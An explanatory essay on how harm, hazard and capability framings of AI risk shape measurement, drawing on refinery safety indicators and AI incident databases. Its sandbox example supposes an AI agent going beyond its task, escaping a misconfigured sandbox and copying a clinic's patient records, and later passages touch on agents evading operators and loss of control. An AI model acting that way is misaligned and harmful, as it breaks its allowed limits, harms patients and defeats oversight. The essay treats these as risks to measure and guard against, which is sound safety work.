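# What harm-based, hazard-based and capability-based framings of AI risk make measurable

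## Capability, hazard and harm as three points at which a risk can be measured

People who work on the safety and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) describe its risks in three main ways. Some start from harm, the damage a system does, as when a chatbot's wrong dosage advice puts a patient in hospital. Some start from hazard, a source of harm or a dangerous condition that could lead to it, such as a medical chatbot running with nobody checking its dosage advice. Others start from capability, what a system can do when competent people prompt and equip it, such as breaking into a computer server, whether or not it does so in ordinary use.

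Framing a risk means choosing one of these starting points, and the choice largely determines what evidence people collect. Regulators who start from harm keep registers of incidents, events in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. Engineers who start from hazard study how a system could reach a dangerous condition and test its safeguards, the technical and organisational measures that prevent that condition or stop it from doing damage. Developers who start from capability run evaluations (structured tests of a model), often before release, and may commit to extra protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

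Evidence about capability, hazard and harm becomes available at different times. A system's abilities can be tested before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, but injuries can be counted only after they happen. Anyone deciding whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system needs to know which measurements can serve as leading indicators, meaning they change early enough for someone to prevent the loss. Comparing these measurements requires terms with fixed meanings, and the field uses its main terms loosely.

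### Harm, risk and exposure

AI policy has borrowed heavily from the basic vocabulary that product-safety engineers settled long ago. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this guide the root of many international standards.

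The guide's definition of harm is too narrow for AI because it omits rights. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a longer list in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which includes violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to communities. Perset and Aranda also note that harm can precede wide deployment, since training a model on proprietary information could already infringe copyright. For AI, harm therefore needs to mean actual damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment.

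The word "combination" in the definition of risk doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them is the simplest way, but it discards information. A failure that costs £1 million once in a thousand years has the same average annual cost as one that costs £1,000 every year, but the two call for different preparations. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick proposed keeping the parts separate and describing a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this approach to AI.

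Management standards define risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. The objectives are the organisation's own, so a firm could follow this definition and record a customer's injury only as a possible lawsuit. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts this definition with the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk in nearly the same words as Guide 51 and concentrates on health, safety and fundamental rights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its outline of the risk management process from the management standards but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because the aim is to protect people. That priority seems right, and the Guide 51 definition is the one that makes the three framings comparable.

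In the ISO/IEC guide, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A cracked ladder in a locked shed is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. Analysts usually measure exposure by counting use, such as the miles that a fleet of cars drives or the sessions that people hold with a chatbot. Ten injuries in a thousand sessions is a rate 10,000 times higher than ten injuries in ten million sessions.

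### The several meanings of "hazard"

"Hazard" is a more ambiguous term, partly because engineers may name a hazard after either its origin or the harm they expect. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the electrotechnical standards body's online vocabulary, gives "toxic hazard" and "drowning hazard" as examples. Drowning is a harm, so the same entry can appear in a list of hazards and a list of harms. IEC (2013) also notes that French uses "risque" for both hazard and risk.

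The OECD uses "hazard" mainly for events. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards.

System safety engineers use "hazard" to mean a state of a system. The leading text, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), covers System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards by modelling who or what controls each part of a system. The handbook defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. In its example, a chemical plant releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from people. The release is a hazard even though it harms nobody. The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers can control the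 release but not the wind.

An analyst using the system safety definition could honestly report a hazard in a month when another, relying on the OECD's monitor, reports none. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a command line, is working in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. An administrator's mistake has left the sandbox able to reach outside machines. In system safety terms, the hazard lasts from when the connection opens until somebody closes it, and the administrator's mistake is a cause of the hazard. The OECD definition is less clear. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", which could include an open connection. But the OECD's monitor gathers its cases from public sources, according to *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's explanation of the terms, so it will normally miss a bad network setting until something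 happens that people write about.

Some authors treat capability itself as the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the literature on safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments that the most capable general-purpose models are acceptably safe in a given context. It finds that this literature focuses on capabilities, and its own worked example lists the capability to assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a "hazardous event". Guide 51's phrase "potential source of harm" is broad enough to allow this. The *STPA Handbook* is stricter. Leveson and Thomas do not count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, even though it could end in a crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, skill at finding software flaws is not in itself a hazard, since defenders need it as much as attackers do.

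These differences have led to at least one documented mix-up. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out a classification for AIAAIC, an organisation that runs a public database of AI incidents and controversies. According to *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for the Paris AI Action Summit, cited that paper as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall has an interest in the matter, since he founded AIAAIC and co-wrote the taxonomy, but the paper's title supports his complaint, and *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of speech generators, confirms that AIAAIC defines harms as actual negative impacts. Pownall and Kanayama also found the opposite error in a Microsoft taxonomy, which lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. Their own article describes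 risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out probability.

Hazard, near miss and capability are clearest as separate terms. A hazard is a source of harm or a system condition that could lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it could have.

### The chain from capability to harm

For a system's abilities to lead to harm, the model must be capable of the dangerous act, have access to tools, passwords or a network connection, and have some tendency to act, which researchers call propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capability and propensity separately for assessment, and a model may well be able to break into a server but never try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives capability, autonomy and external access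 one variable each and treats the weakness of safeguards apart from these, because different routes to disaster need different combinations.

Then a safeguard has to fail or be missing, which puts the system in a hazardous state. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring the ethics of AI systems, places this state between a safe state and a loss state. No loss has occurred yet, but one could. Exposure increases with how long the state lasts and how much the system is used during it. Harm, if it occurs, comes last. This order is logical, and events may happen in a different order, since a safeguard may have been broken for weeks before any agent tests it.

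The agent in the leaky sandbox can go through the whole chain from capability to hazard to harm. The case is hypothetical, but the *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as evidence that frontier models are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

| Step | In the example | What somebody can record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit a flaw in a server | Capability framing: a test result, such as the share of practice servers it broke into |
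| Access and tendency to act | The agent has a command line, and in some runs it goes beyond its task | The share of test runs in which it tries |
| Failed safeguard | The rule that should block outside traffic does not work | Hazard framing: the result of a test of the rule |
| Hazardous state | The sandbox can reach machines that nobody authorised the agent to touch | Hazard framing: the unsafe network condition, with the dates it began and ended |
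| Exposure | Agents run 400 sessions while the connection is open | The number of sessions |
| Harm | An agent enters a clinic's server, copies patient records and halts bookings for a day | Harm framing: the damage to the clinic and its patients |

Definitions differ on whether the agent in the last row has done harm if it enters the server, looks around and leaves. The ISO/IEC definition does not cover this case, because no person, property or environment has been damaged. The *STPA Handbook* lets stakeholders decide which losses count, and they may include a leak of sensitive information. Pownall and Kanayama argue that a security breach should not be called a harm because it is "not inherently harmful". Under the wider definition, the entry is an incident if it exposed private records, because that damages somebody's rights, and a near miss if it damaged nothing.

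A little probability makes the relation between the steps exact. For one session, the chance of damage by this route is

$$P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{able, tries}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{all of these})$$

where the bar means "given that". Take invented figures: the model is certainly able, it tries in one session in 1,000, the safeguards fail one time in 50, and half of the break-ins do damage. That gives one damaging break-in per 100,000 sessions, or about ten in a million sessions.

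If the first factor, capability, is zero, the product is zero whatever the state of the safeguards. Developers and government testers use this logic when they make an inability argument, which is that a route to harm is closed because the model cannot do the dangerous thing. If capability is one, the product can still be anything from zero to one. A high score on a capability test is therefore a reason to measure the other factors, but by itself it gives almost no estimate of the risk.

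The other factors also change with the first, because a more capable agent is better at defeating the same safeguard. For this reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the same concern as a gap, the AI's capability minus the capability to control it, and adds that this difference has a numerical meaning only if both are measured on the same scale.

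### What each framing leaves out

Capability tests give no information about harms that require no unusual ability. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by a simple weighted sum can treat women unfairly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses biased output from a language model as its example of a hazard and rates its severity "Critical", but capability thresholds for hacking or weapons knowledge would not detect that bias.

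Capability tests can underestimate even the abilities they target. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. This weakens inability arguments, which require the capability to be absent, not just unobserved. Benchmark results alone also cannot reliably predict real-world risk, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

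An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University takes the objection further. It argues that good governance should start from the harm and trace its causes, rather than start from a model's capability and work out how it might hurt someone. It acknowledges that supporters of controls on models think acting at the training and release stages reduces later misuse. The supporters have a point about acts that only a very capable model can perform, because the developer can measure one factor in the product above before release, but their argument does not apply to biased hiring.

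Hazard analysis covers both cases, since an analyst can list a biased ranking as a hazard as easily as an open network connection. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) shows how to turn a hazard into a constraint that can be checked. In its example, the hazard that an agent sends sensitive data to outsiders becomes the constraint that the agent must not do so. The weakness is that someone has to think of the hazard first. Inspecting the parts one at a time is not enough, because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes, a system can reach a hazardous state even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it.

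Removing a hazard may also do less good than it appears to. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws a comparison with the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, when the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay argues that hollowed-out public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Counting removed hazards therefore does not measure how many people are better off. Part of this criticism does not apply to Leveson and Thomas's method, which begins by asking stakeholders which losses they want to prevent and only then looks for hazards. However, the method can still miss losses that no stakeholder named.

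Harms can be counted without anyone having foreseen their causes. If a hiring tool turns away qualified applicants and they can prove it, the case is counted whether the cause was bad data, a careless employer or an untested model. But people have to notice a harm and be able to describe it before it can be counted. *Name it to tame it* lists reputational and psychological harm as hard to quantify, and the International AI Safety Report, in the passage that Computer Weekly cited, found that data on the frequency and severity of harm were limited for the vast majority of AI risks.

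Until the first harm occurs, the count of harms is zero whatever the state of the system. In the sandbox example, it would be zero both in a month when the network rule worked and in a month when the rule had failed and 400 sessions ran with an open connection that no agent happened to use.

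## What makes a measurement a leading indicator

A record of zero fatal explosions doesn't show that an oil refinery or chemical plant is safe, because a plant can go decades without one while its pipes corrode. These industries faced this problem long before AI developers did, so their safety specialists distinguish leading indicators from lagging ones, which change only after losses have occurred. Much of the debate about how to tell them apart followed a 2005 explosion at a refinery that had recently reported its lowest ever injury rate.

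### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Its relief devices opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), company officials had received warnings for several years and did not intervene effectively.

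In July 2004, the site's managers told a visiting BP executive that its rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". But between 2002 and 2004, losses of containment, in which gas or liquid escapes from equipment, rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety actions that staff had closed fell from 95% to 79%, and the manager responsible said it had fallen since 2003, when BP removed the measure from its bonus formula. BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because injury rates had improved. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

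At the Board's urging, BP commissioned an outside review of its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of good process safety (control over fires, explosions and toxic releases). The panel noted that other companies used injury rates this way too. Training, machine guards and protective equipment prevent most falls and cuts, but they don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken level gauge. BP could therefore get better at preventing ordinary injuries while the risk of an explosion grew.

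### Heinrich's accident triangle

People have long believed that few injuries mean few disasters. In 1931 the American insurance engineer H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety trainers draw these figures as a triangle, and many people have concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom must reduce the severe ones at the top.

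*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) cites Andrew Hale's argument that people misread Heinrich's triangle when they take minor accidents to be precursors of major ones. Heinrich's ratio concerned accidents of the same kind. A person who slips on an oily floor may get a bruise or a fractured skull, so the number of slips is informative about fractured skulls but not about explosions.

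Hopkins's main example is the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable injury rate but managed its major hazards poorly before it exploded. The process safety expert Trevor Kletz, whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, found very low injury rates at the companies involved in many of the accidents he described, and thought these rates had made the companies complacent. Kletz and Hopkins chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often a low injury rate accompanies good control of major hazards. They do show that a plant can have both a low injury rate and a high risk of explosion, so a low rate alone is not evidence of safety.

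The Baker Panel believed that both minor and severe accidents mostly stem from weak management systems, but that an effective system for preventing injuries does not ensure an effective one for preventing explosions.

The triangle works better when small and large events develop through the same physical process. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its level transmitter in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed out of range for over an hour. The Board judged these episodes less serious than the final one but "similar in kind". Operators did not report them, and managers did not review the computer records that showed them.

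### Process safety indicators in Britain and the United States

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published a guide to process safety indicators, HSG254, in 2006. The guide describes a plant's protections as a series of barriers, each with holes, and recommends that managers choose a leading and a lagging indicator for every barrier. For alarms, the leading indicator might be the share that work when an inspector tests them, and the lagging indicator the number that fail when they are needed. The HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance". It helps managers check the tests themselves, because alarms that pass every test but fail in use suggest that the tests are missing something.

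In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board and the Baker Panel both called for better metrics across the industry. CCPS, the chemical industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety, produced a guide partly in response, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the releases with the greatest consequences, such as those that kill someone or cause a large fire.
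- Tier 2 counts releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such as pressure going beyond its safe limit.
- Tier 4 covers management activity, such as whether staff complete training, inspections and corrective actions on time.

The tiers form a pyramid like Heinrich's but cover only process safety, so a sprained ankle on the stairs does not count. They run from the most lagging measures at the top to the most leading at the bottom. Companies report the upper two tiers publicly and use the lower two mainly to manage their own sites.

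The Baker Panel pointed out that a plant can be up to date with every inspection and still have equipment fail. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a 2016 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, is less careful, promising that a programme built on barriers or tiers "will serve as your crystal ball".

### Hopkins's objection to the leading/lagging line

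Hopkins found that neither the Baker Panel's report nor HSG254 distinguishes consistently between leading and lagging indicators. The Baker Panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, yet it also told the company to track fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, all of which it classed as lagging. In Hopkins's view, BP's injury rate was a bad guide to explosions because it measured the wrong type of hazard, not because it was a lagging indicator.

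HSG254 contains three incompatible ways of drawing the line, as Hopkins shows by sorting its examples.

| What the plant measures | By the guide's formal definition | By most of the guide's examples | By whether it measures an input or an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
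| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The middle row is hard to classify as leading or lagging. When an alarm fails a test, the plant has already had a gap in its protection, perhaps for months, so the result comes after one failure and, with luck, before a worse one. Hopkins also warns against relying on the top row alone, because a plant can test every alarm on schedule and find that many are broken.

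He proposes asking whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A regulator can use deaths across a whole industry to judge how well the industry manages safety, but a single site may go years without a death and has to count something more common. Suppose a plant's chance of a major explosion doubles from 2% to 4% a year. The chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from about 82% to about 66%, so ten years without an explosion would hardly distinguish the two levels of risk. Leaks are frequent enough to reveal a change. If they occurred independently at a steady rate, chance would typically move an annual count of 399 by about 20, and at Texas City the count rose by 208.

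The number of reported events can also rise or fall because people become more or less willing to report them. At Texas City, incidents were probably underreported. The refinery's plan listed the risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", and three of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system were missing from every BP database.

Hopkins concludes that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is largely irrelevant for judging how well a company manages safety. That seems right for an annual management review, but someone deciding whether to shut down a unit tonight needs to know whether an indicator would change before an explosion or only after it.

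### Leveson's assumption-based indicators

In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, a 2013 working paper, Nancy Leveson suggests that indicators that apply across a whole industry may not exist or may not be particularly effective, and that this may explain the lack of progress in finding them. Her 2015 paper, *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, gives maintenance backlog as an example of a general indicator and proposes deriving indicators from the particular system instead.

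She starts from the premise that every safe design rests on assumptions. Engineers assume that people will build and operate the system as intended, and that later changes to the system or its surroundings will not invalidate the original analysis. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) summarises the method for aviation. Accidents occur when an assumption was wrong from the start or became wrong over time. Analysts should therefore identify the vulnerabilities, list the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators from those assumptions and plan what to do next.

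Staff at the Texas City refinery had marked overfilling of the tower as "not credible" in their hazard review, but start-up records repeatedly contradicted this assumption. An engineer monitoring the assumption would only have needed to count the start-ups in which the level went out of range.

The safety of the sandbox in the previous section likewise depends on two assumptions, that the network rule blocks outside traffic and that the agent lacks the skill to get around it. A weekly test of the rule checks the first, and a capability evaluation checks the second. A new model might have that skill, which would invalidate the safety case even if nobody changed the network.

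The method covers only the assumptions that somebody has written down. Indicators specific to one refinery also can't be used to rank it against another, and CCPS lists comparison between companies among the purposes of its metrics. A regulator overseeing many firms has good reason to want a few common numbers, but the people running a particular system also need to monitor the assumptions specific to it.

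### Three tests for a leading indicator

The disagreements over HSG254 become easier to settle once "leading" describes the relation between a measurement and a particular loss. A count of leaks lags behind the leaks and may lead an explosion. In the rest of the text, a measurement is a leading indicator of a loss if it passes three tests:

1. The measurement changes before the loss occurs.
2. Evidence or an explicit model links the change to the loss.
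3. The change leaves time for a defined action that could prevent the loss or make it smaller.

BP's injury rate fails the linkage test for explosions, although it may pass for falls. The tower's level readings pass all three tests. They went out of range years before the explosion, physics explains how an overfilled tower produces a cloud of flammable vapour, and BP had time to repair the level transmitter or replace the vent stack with a flare. Site managers had considered the vent stacks in 2002 and decided to keep them.

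How much warning is enough depends on the action. Ten minutes' warning gives operators time to close a valve but not to replace a vent stack. The measurement also has to be frequent enough, since an annual audit can miss a hazard that appears in March and causes a death in June. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that annual assessments of AI will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

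An indicator has a defined action when somebody has decided beforehand what they will do at a given reading. BP had the leak counts but did not manage by them. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers tied to observable indicators, and suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow AI progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. That threshold is clear, but revising an assumption doesn't protect anyone until a planner attaches a protective measure to it.

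They also call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. By the tests used here, the claim is plausible for capability gains but incomplete for harm, because someone would still have to show how those gains lead to a particular loss through access, propensity and failed safeguards.

### Validating an indicator for a loss that has never happened

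To check whether an indicator predicts accidents, analysts usually collect readings from many sites, wait, and compare the sites that had accidents with those that did not. This is difficult even in oil refining. The Baker Panel thought past process accidents had limited value for predicting future ones, because they are infrequent and their causes are often unrelated.

Looking backwards from accidents is easier but can mislead. Research that Hopkins cites found warning signs before virtually every major accident. Leveson agrees that there are always such signs, but adds that people may be able to recognise them only afterwards. Judging how well a sign predicts accidents also requires knowing how often it appears when no accident follows. Suppose that ten of 1,000 hypothetical plants explode, and that all ten had a backlog of repairs. If 200 of the other plants also had a backlog, then only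 ten of the 210 plants with a backlog exploded, or just under 5%. The backlog is still informative, because the rate for all plants is 1%, but an investigator who visited only the ten wrecked sites would have thought it a near-certain predictor.

No one can study past cases of a loss that has never occurred, such as an AI agent causing a disaster that its operators cannot stop, so the evidence linking an indicator to that loss has to come from other sources.

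A measurement can be a leading indicator because a known mechanism connects it to a later event. For example, an engineer can work out that an overfilled tower will discharge through the relief devices without waiting for it to happen. Mechanism is the strongest basis when the physics or the software is well understood, but a model of the mechanism can leave out causes. Leveson criticizes indicators derived from traditional hazard analysis for this reason, because they cover only the causes the analysis considers.

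Smaller losses of the same kind can also be evidence for the link. Nuclear regulators assume this when they estimate how close each reactor malfunction came to damaging the core. The evidence on Heinrich's triangle suggests that small losses are most informative about larger ones that happen in the same way. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, for example, that is evidence about the risk of a larger deletion happening in the same way. It is much less informative about the risk that an agent will deliberately evade its operators, just as falls on the stairs were uninformative about the tower.

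Experiments are the remaining source of evidence that an indicator is linked to a loss, and AI developers can use them more easily than refinery managers, who cannot cause an explosion to test an indicator. A developer can copy the sandbox, deliberately open the network connection, put decoy servers on the other side and count how many agents reach them. If agents that score higher on a hacking evaluation also reach the decoys more often, the experiment shows some link between the evaluation and the loss. The result holds for the conditions tested, and an agent may behave differently when the task, the tools or the apparent stakes change.

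A warning that prevents a disaster also removes the evidence that would have confirmed it. If a developer withholds a model because of a worrying score and no disaster follows, the record is the same as it would have been after a false alarm. The developer can still test the intermediate steps by running the withheld model against the decoys and checking whether the safeguards it would have faced in use would have stopped it.

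## Counting harm through incident databases and mandatory reports

An incident count measures losses that have already happened, so nobody needs an experiment to link it to harm. Changes in the count are harder to explain. Recorded AI incidents have multiplied since 2022, which may be because the systems have become more dangerous, people are using them more, or journalists and companies are reporting more of what goes wrong.

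Most of the published figures come from two registers. The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which human editors write up cases one at a time. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds its cases in the news automatically.

### From a news report to a counted incident

In May 2026, scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice and defrauded her mother in the San Francisco Bay Area with a fake kidnapping call. The case is number 1505 in the AI Incident Database. For each case, an editor first files the news story as a report, which counts only as evidence. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) then requires four checks. The source must describe a specific event, and that event must involve harm or near harm. The harm must be one that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The database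 must not already contain the event. If a second newspaper covers the call, or the victim sues, the editor adds the new document to number 1505 and the incident count stays the same.

The database's incidents include some near misses. A voice-cloning scam counts even if a bank employee stops the payment, because something outside the system prevented the loss. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked as designed. An oil company using the American Petroleum Institute's tiers would probably want to count that shutdown as a challenge to a safety system.

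Editors date an incident by when it happened, and use the date the story was published only as a last resort. Entries can be added years late. For example, in September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, based on a television report from October 2022.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and a man in Indore reportedly lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, but each counts as one incident. Atherton and McGregor also let editors keep an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for events within it, when both are useful.

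The OECD's monitor automates this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then sorts each story into a category, such as incident, hazard, beneficial use or unrelated. In one case note published by the OECD, the system classes a warning by Anthropic about existential risks from its own AI as a hazard because the story describes a plausible future harm but no actual one, so a count of hazards partly measures how often people talk about danger.

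### Why the two counts differ

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

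The OECD monitor covers more because its software works in many languages and isn't limited by staff time, while the AI Incident Database depends on editors who check each case. Stanford HAI considers the edited records better in quality but slower to appear, and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Near misses and hazards don't explain the gap between the two counts, since the edited database includes some near misses and the OECD figure of 435 excludes stories that the monitor classes as hazards.

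Both series rise steeply, but neither independently confirms the other, because both rely largely on the news and a surge of media interest in AI would raise them together. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 (OECD, *Event Registry data*), so part of any rise across that date may come from the change. The OECD's analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can shrink while its number of cases grows, if other themes grow faster.

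Editors' choices affect the newest figures in the other database. It added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, and by mid-September the numbering had reached 1697. Many of the 148 entries describe older events, so the equivalent annual rate of 592 does not by itself show another leap from the 362 counted for 2025. At least 15 come from Kosovo, because one editor, Atherton, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and do not measure how often harm occurred in a place. Editors also add old cases to the totals for past years, so the 2025 figure will probably rise.

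### What a rising count can mean

A simple identity separates the possible causes of a rise:

$$\text{observed count} = \text{rate per unit of use} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

The rate is how often harm occurs per unit of use, and exposure is the total use. The share reported is the fraction of incidents that end up in the database, which depends on journalists, victims, companies and editors.

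The count of reported incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. If the share of incidents reported stayed the same, whether AI became more or less harmful per use depends on how much use grew. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78). If use grew by only a fifth, incidents per use rose by about 29% (1.55 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.29).

The share reported matters just as much. If use grew by a fifth and the share of incidents that editors and journalists caught grew by a quarter, the rate would have risen by less than 4%. Use, the rate and the share reported are all unknown, so the count alone cannot show how much each one changed.

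If use doubles and the rate of harm falls by 22%, there are still more victims than before, so a government planning support for fraud victims should look at the total. The rate matters for judging whether the systems are getting safer. Aviation reports both, and the AI Incident Database cites it as a model. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

### A test against California's collision records

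Researchers can check a media-based count only where a better count exists, which is rare. One exists for self-driving cars in California, where state law requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. The state therefore has all three factors of the identity, or close to it.

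Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these records to test the AI Incident Database. They borrowed their approach from epidemiologists, who have to use late and incomplete case reports to judge whether a disease is spreading. The researchers tried to identify which phase a type of incident had reached, rather than its exact rate. The six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The researchers applied the same rule to both sets of records, assigning each month to a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising, and compared the results.

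The two records hardly agreed. The database never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, so the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, was

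$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but calculates its percentages from 85. The discrepancy needs correcting, although a correlation of 0.123 would be indistinguishable from zero with either number.

Nearly two-thirds of the mismatches fall in the 46 months, out of 85, when the database held no self-driving incident. California recorded at least one collision in every month. The comparison is a little unfair because the DMV counts minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover, and a record of newsworthy crashes might follow serious injuries better than it follows all collisions. But the database showed only two of the five abrupt shifts in collisions that a statistical method found in the DMV data.

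Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of incidents by autonomous miles for December 2020 to November 2024, the months with mileage data. The raw count was flat and the rate per million miles fell slightly. They conclude that the incidents are due to growth in driving, not a loss of safety. The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate were constant, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time, so the figures are compatible with either a falling rate or a constant one.

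They also argue that experts can learn more from the database than a formula can. Reading its reports without using the DMV data, they identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the spread of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Their argument is plausible, and reading the reports is certainly better than counting them. However, they already knew what had happened, and a fair test would need experts who did not. The turning points were also changes in the amount of driving, as they acknowledge, not in how dangerous each mile was.

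### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the uses

No regulator counts deepfakes, which are AI-made fake videos, images and voices. Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. For exposure, they used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They counted the stars that users give programs to bookmark them, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

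After these adjustments, the risk signal shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months. The result held when the authors varied the half-life and their other settings. They call the new state "endemic unmitigated". Their six-phase rule would have classed it as "endemic mitigated", but they overrode the rule because they saw no evidence that any intervention had structurally reduced the risk.

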